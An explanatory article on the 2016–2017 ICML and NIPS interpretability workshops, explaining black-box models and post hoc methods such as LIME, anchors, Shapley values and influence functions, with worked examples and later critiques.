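# The ICML and NIPS interpretability workshops of 2016 and 2017 and their link to AI safety

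## What were these meetings, and what problem did they address?

In 2016 and 2017, machine learning researchers held four meetings on interpretability, which is roughly the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave an output. Two were editions of the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York in 2016 and Sydney in 2017. The other two were held at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, abbreviated NeurIPS since 2018). The 2016 conference in Barcelona hosted a workshop called Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems, and the 2017 conference in Long Beach, California, hosted a symposium called Interpretable Machine Learning.

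ICML and NIPS are the two main machine learning conferences. Most attendees at these four meetings were computer scientists and statisticians, but some came from medicine, economics and psychology, and a few were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. They never agreed on an exact definition of interpretability, but they shared a problem that comes from the way models learn.

### How a model becomes a black box

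A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a hospital might want to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, using records of past patients' features (age, blood pressure, whether the patient has asthma) and outcomes. Training usually begins with arbitrary parameters. A computer runs the records through the formula, measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, f(x, θ) is the prediction that parameters θ give for a patient with features x, and y is that patient's actual outcome. The loss, L(f(x, θ), y), is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. Training searches for the θ that makes the average loss over all past patients as small as possible.

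The loss measures only error, so a model with a low average loss may have learned any pattern that predicted the outcome in those records, including one that would be dangerous to act on. The standard example comes from Cost-Effective Health Care, a 1990s project that built models to predict the probability of death. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an ICML tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), retold it. The data yielded a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia. Doctors regard such patients as high-risk and treat them aggressively, and the treatment worked well enough that fewer of them died. A hospital that gave asthmatics less care because of the prediction would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive.

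Whether anyone notices such a rule before the model goes into use depends on the model's form. The simplest models compute a score such as w₀ + w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure + w₃ × asthma and convert it to a probability. If w₃ is negative, a doctor who reads the weights will see that and object.

A deep neural network has no such list to read. It consists of layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The first layer mixes asthma with age and blood pressure, the second mixes those mixtures again, and after a few layers no single number stands for asthma any more. A large network has millions of weights. Large ensembles are also hard to interpret. A random forest, for example, trains hundreds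 of decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no questions) and averages their answers. Anyone can follow one tree, but nobody can hold several hundred in mind and work out how they jointly produce a prediction for an asthmatic patient of sixty.

Researchers call such models black boxes, meaning that even an engineer who can print every weight cannot readily tell from them why the model produced a given output. ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the notice announcing the Sydney workshop, uses the term in this sense. It names deep neural networks, kernel methods (which predict by comparing a new case with past ones) and large ensembles, and states that the "black-box nature" of these models "offers little comfort to decision makers".

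People put up with this because black boxes often predict better. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who worked on the pneumonia problem, wrote in an abstract for the Barcelona workshop, printed in the workshop book of NIPS (2016), that the most accurate models, such as deep networks, boosted trees and random forests, are usually not very intelligible, and that the most intelligible models are usually less accurate. He then described a method that he said often avoids having to choose between the two.

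### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

The four meetings covered both ways of responding to a black box. One is to replace it with a transparent model, which is simple enough in form for a person to understand directly. A short list of if-then rules qualifies, and one of the Barcelona papers trained such a list to recommend treatments for asthma patients, weighing outcomes against cost. Caruana's method, a generalized additive model, is slightly more complex. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values, with some extra terms for pairs of features. He reported that in the pneumonia case this form let people recognise the surprising patterns in the data and remove them from the model.

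The other response is to leave the black box unchanged and explain its behaviour after training, which is called post hoc explanation. A crude version would take a single patient, change "asthma" from yes to no, keep everything else the same, and record how much the predicted risk changes. Repeating this for every feature gives a rough ranking of what mattered for that patient.

With a transparent model, the rules a person reads are the ones that produce the prediction. A post hoc explanation is separate from the model and may match what the model does closely or only in part. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) distinguishes the two by when interpretability is introduced. Intrinsic interpretability is built into the model's design from the start, while post hoc interpretability is added afterwards. The paper also divides post hoc explanations into global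 ones, which describe the model as a whole, and local ones, which describe a single prediction.

Some work falls between the two. One Barcelona paper presented GENESIM, a genetic algorithm that turns an ensemble of decision trees into a single tree, which is transparent and could replace the ensemble in use. The terminology was also inconsistent and stayed so for years. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), who advocate transparent models, complained that papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability and vice versa. They thought review papers had "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing a model that needs no explaining.

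### Workshops, symposia and the main track

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which offer more than one way to present work. The main track takes finished papers, which referees review and mostly reject. Paper Digest's *NIPS 2016 Highlights* (2016) reported about 2,400 submissions and 569 acceptances that year, a little under one in four. Referees tend to judge a paper against others of its kind, by the proofs and benchmarks that the field already accepts, so papers on a subject with no agreed measure of success are at a disadvantage.

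Workshops follow the main conference. In its call for proposals, NIPS (2016) said their purpose was to provide "an informal forum" for important questions, and it encouraged organisers to bring controversial issues and open problems. Each workshop day had seven hours of meetings, and most of the rooms held up to 300 people. ICML's *Call for Workshops* (2016) similarly invited proposals on "emerging and futuristic research topics" and welcomed work in progress. Proposers submitted a topic, a motivation and a list of speakers, and the workshop chairs and conference organisers chose among the proposals. The organisers of each chosen workshop then controlled its content, which the call described as "largely autonomous from the main conference".

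This is why a workshop is the easiest way for a new concern to enter a conference. A few organizers have to persuade the chairs only once, and can then invite whom they like and select papers by their own standards. The papers can be short and unfinished, and the timetable is quick. In 2016, ICML suggested that workshops close submissions on 2 May and answer authors two weeks later. However, a workshop paper carries much less prestige than one in the main track.

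A NIPS symposium was something between a workshop and the main conference. It ran through an afternoon and evening, before the workshops, in rooms for up to 1,300 people and in one case 4,500. According to the 2016 call, a symposium should have a broad theme that suited the main conference audience and was "an established topic of wider interest to the NIPS community". A workshop should have a more precise topic and a medium-sized audience. NIPS (2017) again asked for a single broad theme for each symposium. Interpretability had a workshop at NIPS in 2016 and a symposium in 2017.

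### The four meetings

Each of the four workshops has an index of its papers. *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) covers the New York meeting, and *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Kim, Malioutov and colleagues, 2017) covers the Sydney one. The full Barcelona list survives in *#NIPS2016* (2016), a post on the research blog Nuit Blanche. Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017) index the Long Beach papers in *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

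| Meeting | Date and city | Organisers (employer where a name first appears) | Invited speakers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI 2016 | 23 June 2016, New York | Been Kim (Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence), Dmitry Malioutov (IBM), Kush Varshney (IBM) | Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang, Hanna Wallach | 24 |
| NIPS 2016 workshop | 9 December 2016, Barcelona | Andrew Gordon Wilson (Cornell), Been Kim, William Herlands (Carnegie Mellon) | Honglak Lee, Finale Doshi-Velez, Rich Caruana, Maya Gupta, Jonathan Pillow, Saleema Amershi | 31 |
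| WHI 2017 | 10 August 2017, Sydney | Kush Varshney, Adrian Weller (Cambridge), Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov | Tony Jebara, Pang Wei Koh, David Sontag | 9 |
| NIPS 2017 symposium | 7 December 2017, Long Beach | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski (Uber AI Labs), Patrice Simard (Microsoft Research), Rich Caruana (Microsoft Research), William Herlands | Jerry Zhu, among others; in a debate, Yann LeCun, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana; on a panel, Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou and Zachary Lipton | 25 |

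Kim helped to organise three of the four meetings, and had moved to Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, by the time of the Sydney meeting. Caruana spoke in New York and Barcelona, then co-organised the Long Beach meeting and moderated its panel. The speakers came from a wider range of fields than the organisers. Athey is an economist, Feldman is a psychologist who studies how people learn concepts, and Pillow is a neuroscientist who spoke in Barcelona about finding structure in brain scans.

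The papers also covered a wide range of topics. The Barcelona list includes a method for predicting which websites hackers will attack and a study of how much memory Atari-playing programs use, and the Long Beach index has papers on stressed plants, the Amazon catalogue and the retina. Many of these authors treated interpretability as a useful property of a tool built for another purpose.

Other meetings covered the same subject. ICML held a workshop on visualising deep learning in both 2016 and 2017, and in 2017 NIPS also hosted *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, with speakers from computer vision, neuroscience and medicine.

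### What the organisers gave as their reasons

The first WHI's organisers advertised a technical motive. In ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), they called it "a very exciting time" for the subject because the advances in optimisation and statistical inference behind black-box models were starting to benefit interpretable models too. Their entry did not cover who needed interpretable models, or for what.

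The organisers kept that passage for the Sydney workshop and added examples of people making decisions. They wrote that doctors choose treatments, judges decide on prison sentences, and business executives decide whether to enter a market or buy a company. Predictive models increasingly support such decisions. The organisers argued that researchers must develop methods that produce interpretable models with excellent accuracy if these people are to adopt the predictions, trust them and use them safely. Topics in the ICML (2017) programme included rule learning, the psychology of concept learning, debugging machine learning systems, and interpretability in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

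The Barcelona workshop focused on what a model can teach people about the world. Wilson, Kim and Herlands wanted methods that could predict accurately and also learn structure giving "new fundamental insights into the data". Their example was a complex model that predicts crime over long periods. Researchers who interpreted what it had learned might find out what drives crime and so help design better public policy. If the model turned out to rely on the geometry of crime clusters, they could use that knowledge to build a better one. The aim in this example is to learn from a model that predicts well, not to check one that people distrust.

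A year later, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the notice for the NIPS symposium in Long Beach, repeated the crime example nearly word for word. The organisers wrote of "an explosion of interest" in interpreting models, with profound implications for explainable machine learning, causality, safe AI, social science, automatic scientific discovery, human-computer interaction, crowdsourcing, machine teaching and AI ethics. They also added a second example, arguing that black-box models would not suffice to make the AI systems in self-driving cars safe, because people need ways to understand "their rare but costly mistakes". The call for papers listed "Safe AI and AI Ethics" as a topic and welcomed arguments for and against interpretability, and the programme included a formal debate.

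"Safe AI" could mean two things to the people at the symposium. Near-term safety concerns failures of systems already in use or soon to be, such as medical models and self-driving cars. Long-term safety concerns advanced future AI systems that might pursue goals their makers did not intend, or resist correction. Viktoriya Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, used the same two labels in *Deep Safety* (Krakovna, 2018), her report on the conference. She listed the symposium's debate under near-term safety, along with a keynote on fairness and the workshops on security. Her long-term list included the Aligned AI workshop and papers on how a machine might infer what a person really wants.

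## What methods for explaining a model's predictions were presented?

Three post hoc methods connected with the meetings are still in use in 2026. LIME and Shapley values are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Influence functions instead estimate how much each training example contributed. Researchers gave mostly practical reasons for these methods, such as helping users decide whether to trust a prediction and helping engineers find faults.

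### LIME: a simple formula for one prediction

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. LIME relies on the fact that a complicated curve looks nearly straight if you zoom in far enough. A short formula can't summarise a large neural network, but it may describe fairly well how the network behaves on inputs close to a particular one.

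Suppose a model has judged a sentence to be positive, and someone wants to know which words were responsible. LIME takes five steps:

1. Describe the sentence in terms a person can read, here as a list of the words present. The model itself may use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.
2. Make many variants of the sentence by deleting words at random.
3. Run every variant through the model and record the output.
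4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the outputs from the presence or absence of each word, using only a few words and making errors on heavily weighted variants count for more.

The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. For an image, the method greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

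the g in G that minimises ℒ(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box and G is a family of simple models, such as linear formulas. The term ℒ measures how badly g imitates f near x. It adds up πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all variants z, where z′ is the readable version of z. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls. The term Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any formula with more than K words, which simply rules such formulas out.

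One test of LIME used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this collection of posts, and its accuracy didn't reveal the problem because the held-out posts had the same pattern.

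In New York, the same researchers defended the general approach of explaining a model from the outside in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). They objected to the usual alternative to a black box at the time, a transparent model, arguing that no short set of rules could judge the sentiment of English sentences accurately, because the vocabulary is large and words such as "not" affect their neighbours. They also argued that engineers who explain a model from the outside can replace it with a better one without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and can compare models of different types on equal terms. Users also vary in how much detail they can take. In one case 41 rules were overwhelming, while in another a user patiently analysed 29,050.

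One example used the same kind of bar chart to explain how two sentiment models classified the sentence "This is not bad." The first was a logistic regression on single words, and the second was an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order. For the LSTM, LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". The network had responded to the combination, but LIME's linear formula has no term for combinations, so it credited the words separately. A reader who took the chart literally might conclude that the network treats "bad" as a positive word.

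Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged such limits. Patches of an image cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the whole image is sepia. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will be faithful to it, although the user can measure how poor the fit is. They also accepted that some decisions require an exact explanation for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable in those cases.

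### aLIME: rules that show where they apply

A LIME explanation holds near one input, but it does not show how near. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), presented in Barcelona, introduced a variant called aLIME (the "a" stands for anchor) to deal with this. The paper used three quantities to assess whether people can predict what a model will do. Coverage is how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, precision is how often they are right, and effort is the work it takes them. Linear LIME can have high precision and low effort, but people have to guess its coverage and may apply an explanation to cases where it no longer holds.

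An anchor is an if-then rule that fixes a prediction so firmly that changes to the rest of the input hardly ever matter. For one person in a census dataset, the rule was that if someone has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict a salary of $50,000 or less. Formally, a rule c is a set of conditions that x satisfies, and

Precision(c) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for a random z that satisfies c.

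The algorithm looks for the shortest rule c whose precision is at least 1 − ε, where ε is typically 0.05. Shorter rules are easier to read and usually cover more cases, whereas a rule that listed every feature of x would be perfectly precise but apply only to x. Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the algorithm adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that gives the highest precision. It estimates precision by sampling, and draws only enough samples to be confident which condition is best.

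Anchors made it easy to see that a model for answering questions about pictures used very little of each question. For one picture, it answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing "What", including "What is the ground made of?", and it answered "2" to questions containing "many".

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared the methods on two models of 400 decision trees each, one predicting salaries and the other whether patients would return to hospital. The anchors were more precise than linear LIME at every level of coverage. However, the comparison used simulated users, and Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that the data suited rules. Two anchors covered 65% of the input space for the salary model and 81% for the hospital model.

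The precision figure also depends on where the random inputs come from. In one test, the researchers kept a few patches of a zebra photograph and filled the rest with pieces of random images, and the model still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time. They admitted that the resulting pictures looked nothing like real ones. The 95% figure therefore applies to these collages, and the model could behave differently on ordinary photographs.

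### LIME's instability

Other researchers soon used LIME. One of the Barcelona papers listed by Nuit Blanche used it to colour chemical structures by their effect on a fuel's predicted octane rating. In the ICML programme for Sydney, another team used it to explain active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people should label next.

LIME is still popular. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, call it one of the most prominent model-agnostic methods and survey the many versions researchers have built to fix its problems. The most frequent complaint, according to *Green LIME* (2025), is instability. Because LIME generates random variants of the input, two runs on the same prediction can give different, sometimes conflicting, explanations. This is a problem because LIME is meant to help people decide what to trust. Using more samples reduces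 the instability but takes longer.

Extra samples do not help with the choice of kernel width. If a model's predicted risk jumps at age 65 and the patient is 60, LIME with a narrow kernel uses only ages close to 60 and gives age no weight. With a wide kernel, it includes people over 65 and gives age a large weight. Both explanations are right at their own scale, and the user has no obvious way to choose between them. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this problem among LIME's main limitations, and adds that the usual way of sampling ignores the dependence between features. For example, LIME may test a medical model on a two-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. The model's prediction for such a case has little bearing on real patients, but it still affects the coefficients.

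### Shapley values: dividing the credit

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his method in the 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each is credited with the increase in earnings when they join. That increase depends on the order of joining, so the method averages it over all possible orders. When the method is used to explain a prediction, the features are the members and the model's output is the earnings.

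Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already applied this idea to predictions. In Barcelona, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) showed that several apparently unrelated methods, including LIME and two techniques for neural networks, approximate the same values. It was one of two prize-winning papers at the workshop (NeurIPS, *Best paper award talks*, 2016).

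Let f(S) be the output one would expect on average if one knew only the features in the set S. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected output on learning feature i. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

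A toy example from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, is small enough to work by hand. Model A gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that it adds 10 for any patient with a cough. Each combination of symptoms is equally common. The expected outputs for a patient who has both symptoms are then:

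| What one knows about the patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Has a fever | 40 | 45 |
| Has a cough | 40 | 50 |
| Has both | 80 | 90 |

In model A, fever adds 20 if it comes first (from 20 to 40) and 40 if it comes second (from 40 to 80), so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Cough also gets 30, by symmetry, and together they account for the whole rise from 20 to 80. In model B, fever adds 20 or 40 and again gets 30. Cough matters more in this model, adding 25 or 45, so it gets a higher value, 35. The two values sum to 65, the rise from 25 to 90.

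Lundberg and Lee's case for these values rested on a theorem that Peyton Young proved in 1985. Suppose that an explanation has the form φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, with one number per feature and a baseline φ₀. Three requirements then leave only one possible set of numbers:

- **Efficiency:** the numbers add up to the model's output.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get the same number.
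- **Monotonicity:** if a feature makes at least as much difference in one model as in another, whatever else one knows, its number in the first model is at least as high.

LIME also fits a formula with one number per feature, and Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make its fit produce Shapley values. A set with s of the M features known must get weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, so the formula must match the model exactly when none or all of the features are known.

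LIME weights each altered input only by its closeness to the original, and this changes the answer. For example, if we treat a deleted symptom in model A as unknown and give weight 1 to the patient with both symptoms known, 0.5 to each patient with one known, and 0.1 to the patient with none, the best-fitting formula assigns 36 to each symptom. Its baseline is about 6.7, when the true baseline is 20, and its total is 78.7 instead of 80. The differences can be much larger. In one of Lundberg and Lee's tests, on a decision tree that used ten features, LIME's standard weights reversed the direction of some effects.

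### Inconsistent scores for tree ensembles

Lundberg and Lee's second paper, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), is in the proceedings of the Sydney workshop (Kim and colleagues). They examined the importance scores built into popular software for tree ensembles and found that a feature's score could go down even though the model had come to rely on that feature more.

The standard score for a single prediction followed the patient's path down the tree and credited each feature with the change in expected output at its split. In the toy models, Model A's tree splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Cough has a larger effect in Model B, so that tree splits on cough first. Cough then gets only 25 (from 25 to 50), despite its larger effect, and fever gets 40 (from 50 to 90). The path method amounts to a Shapley calculation that uses only one of the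 possible feature orders, and a small change in the model can switch that order.

Scores for a whole dataset had the same fault. The usual score, gain, measures how much each split reduces the squared error. In model A, the fever split reduces it by 400 and the cough split by 800. In model B, the fever split reduces it by 800 and the cough split by 625, so gain ranks fever higher even though cough is the more important symptom. Gain was the default in widely used packages.

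Shapley values avoid this, but calculating them directly means considering every subset of features, of which there are about 10³⁰ for 100 features. Lundberg and Lee found a faster exact method for trees, which passes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of subsets that reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. Lundberg and colleagues later reported that a model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

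They also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points of extra risk in model A between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. This supports the claim that Shapley values match intuition in a very simple case, but it doesn't show that they help anyone make a decision.

In another test, Lundberg and Lee predicted the cognitive scores of 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study from 200 gene-expression features. They then grouped participants either by the raw features or by the reasons for each prediction. Groups based on the raw features explained the scores no better than chance. Groups based on reasons from the path method did better, and groups based on Shapley values did better still.

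Within a year, the workshop paper grew into a fully refereed paper in the main track of NIPS 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It presented the idea as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework that unified six existing methods.

### What a Shapley value leaves out

SHAP is now a default choice in much applied work. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain how language models judge financial text. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies them to models that answer questions about images, dividing the credit between the words of the question and the parts of the picture. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a comparison on synthetic data.

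Exact Shapley values remain hard to compute outside special cases such as trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing them is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every model. Most users therefore rely on samples. The survey also warns that the results depend heavily on the choice of f(S), the model's expected output when some features are unknown. Suppose that asthma and inhaler use always occur together, and that a model uses only asthma. Filling in unknown features based on the known ones gives inhaler use half the credit, although the model never uses it. Filling them in independently gives asthma all the credit. Young's theorem does not settle which choice is right, because it applies only after someone has chosen f(S).

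A more basic objection is that a feature can determine the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives several examples. Another can be built from a model with two yes-or-no features, where all four combinations are equally common. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is "yes". When the first is "no", it outputs 0 if the second is "yes" and 4 if the second is "no". For an input with two yeses, the output is 1, and changing the second feature would not affect it. Yet the first feature's Shapley value is 0 and the second's is −0.5. Learning the first feature lowers the expected output by 0.5 if it is learned before the second and raises it by 0.5 if it is learned after, and the Shapley value averages these two changes.

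The values are calculated correctly and meet all three requirements. They show how to divide the gap between this output and the average one among the features. An anchor, such as "if the first feature is yes, the model outputs 1", would be better for someone who wants to know which features would have changed the decision. Many users do not distinguish between these two questions. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) remarks that SHAP takes statistical fluency to interpret, and whether such explanations improve people's decisions is a separate question.

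### Influence functions: tracing a prediction to the training data

LIME and SHAP both take the trained model as given. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) traces predictions back to the training data. It presents a method for estimating how a prediction would change if a particular example had been missing from that data. Removing the example and retraining would measure the change directly, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs.

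Koh and Liang presented this work in the main track of ICML 2017 in Sydney, and Koh was also an invited speaker at the interpretability workshop there. His workshop talk was probably about influence functions too, since he gave a talk at Microsoft Research under the paper's title. This is unconfirmed, because ICML's page for the workshop talk, *Invited Talk* (Koh, 2017), gives no title or abstract.

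The method comes from statistics, where researchers had used it since the 1970s, mostly on small datasets. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the training examples z₁ to zₙ. The trained parameters θ̂ minimise R, so the gradient ∇R(θ̂), the slope of R in every direction, is zero.

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The best parameters shift by some small amount Δ. At the new minimum the slope is again zero:

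∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R. The first of these terms is zero. In the part multiplied by ε, one can ignore the shift altogether, because it would add only a tiny number times another tiny number. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, since each example starts with weight 1/n. To find the effect on a test example, multiply the shift by the slope of the test loss:

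change in test loss from removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means that z was helping with the test example, because the loss rises without it.

A model with a single parameter θ shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the loss is ½(y − θ)² and the training data are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is the mean, 3, and H is 1. The slope of the loss for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will shift θ by −1, to 2. The exact answer is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The formula divides by n where the exact answer divides by n − 1, so the predicted shift is a third too small with three examples but only 1% too small with a hundred.

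The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for all the other examples. H measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the other examples keep the parameters from moving far that way when one example is removed. If it is nearly flat, a single example may have determined where the parameters settled in that direction. With a curvature of 0.1 instead of 10, the same slope moves the parameters 100 times as far. Koh and Liang describe this effect as the "resistance" of the other training points, and it is why their method finds different examples from a search for the most similar ones.

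A model with a million parameters has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix by using standard methods that need only the product of H with a vector. They calculated H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once for each test example. Calculating a training example's influence then took only its gradient and one dot product.

### How well it worked

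Koh and Liang first checked the estimates against actual retraining. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then tried a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, which breaks the assumptions in the derivation. For the 100 most influential training examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. However, they retrained this network from its existing parameters, so the test did not include the randomness of training from scratch.

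Koh and Liang planted a fault in a hospital dataset and tried to find it. The data covered about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, and was used to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those children had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left three readmissions among four children. The resulting model made errors on many children in the test set.

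Reading the model's weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. Influence functions revealed it by showing that, for a child the model had got wrong, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards its error, and the fourth pushed against it. The case shows that a person who can read every weight of a transparent model may still not find out why it fails.

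The same mathematics can be used to attack a model. Koh and Liang calculated how to alter a training image, in ways a person cannot see, to do the most damage to a chosen prediction. They tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its top layer on 1,800 images. They attacked each of the 591 correct test predictions separately. Altering one training image flipped 335 of them (57%), and altering ten flipped all but one.

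The method only estimates the effect of small changes. They left open how to estimate the effect of removing a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

### Influence functions on large language models

Researchers have since used influence functions to study which training documents influenced a large language model's answer. The theory fits these models poorly because its derivation needs a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and developers rarely train a language model that far. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, notes that in neural networks they approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this is the effect of adjusting the existing model for one example while keeping its parameters and its other predictions close to what they were.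 That may be useful, but it differs from the effect of retraining without the example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent findings that influence estimates correspond only weakly to what happens when engineers remove or reweight data.

The Hessian is also far too large even for Koh and Liang's shortcuts, so researchers use cruder approximations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Grosse and colleagues first applied the method at this scale in 2023 and saw signs that it picked up surface features of text more than meaning. Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that their version was worse than BM25, a keyword-search formula from the 1990s, at finding documents that state a given fact. Ruis and colleagues, working with models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, found supporting documents among the 500 most influential in only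 30–55% of cases.

These figures are hard to interpret, because a document that states a fact may not be the one that taught it to the model. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They kept the cases where only the first model had learned the property, then checked whether influence functions identified the sentences responsible. Their models resembled GPT-2, an early language model, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

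On average the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the property itself. The kind of relevance varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation. Some of the examples without the property may still have contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical phenomena, in which removing influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random. A high influence score on a language model is therefore a reason to look at a document, but finding out whether the document mattered still requires retraining without it.

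## What did researchers mean by "interpretable"?

LIME, Shapley values and influence functions explain different aspects of a prediction, yet researchers offered all of them as ways to interpret a model. Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, argued at the New York workshop that the whole field used the term this loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), he observed that papers often declared a model interpretable without defining the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". After surveying the literature, he concluded that it was ill-defined.

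Lipton argued that people ask for interpretations when the usual way to score a model, which is to compare its predictions with the right answers, leaves out something that matters in use. A company that automates hiring, for example, wants decisions that are productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics into a loss function. He wrote that interpretations serve the objectives that "we deem important but struggle to model formally".

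### The goals behind the demand

Lipton found five such goals in the literature. One was trust, which he found hard to define. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, testing its accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But a police force might trust a model to forecast crime rates accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in the data. Trust can also mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If a model fails only on cases that people also get wrong, giving it control makes the results no worse. If another equally accurate model fails on cases that people find easy, it may be worth keeping a human supervisor.

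Some researchers wanted to learn about causes by interpreting models. A regression can reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, but an unobserved factor could always cause both. Interpreting a model can suggest hypotheses, but scientists then have to test them by experiment.

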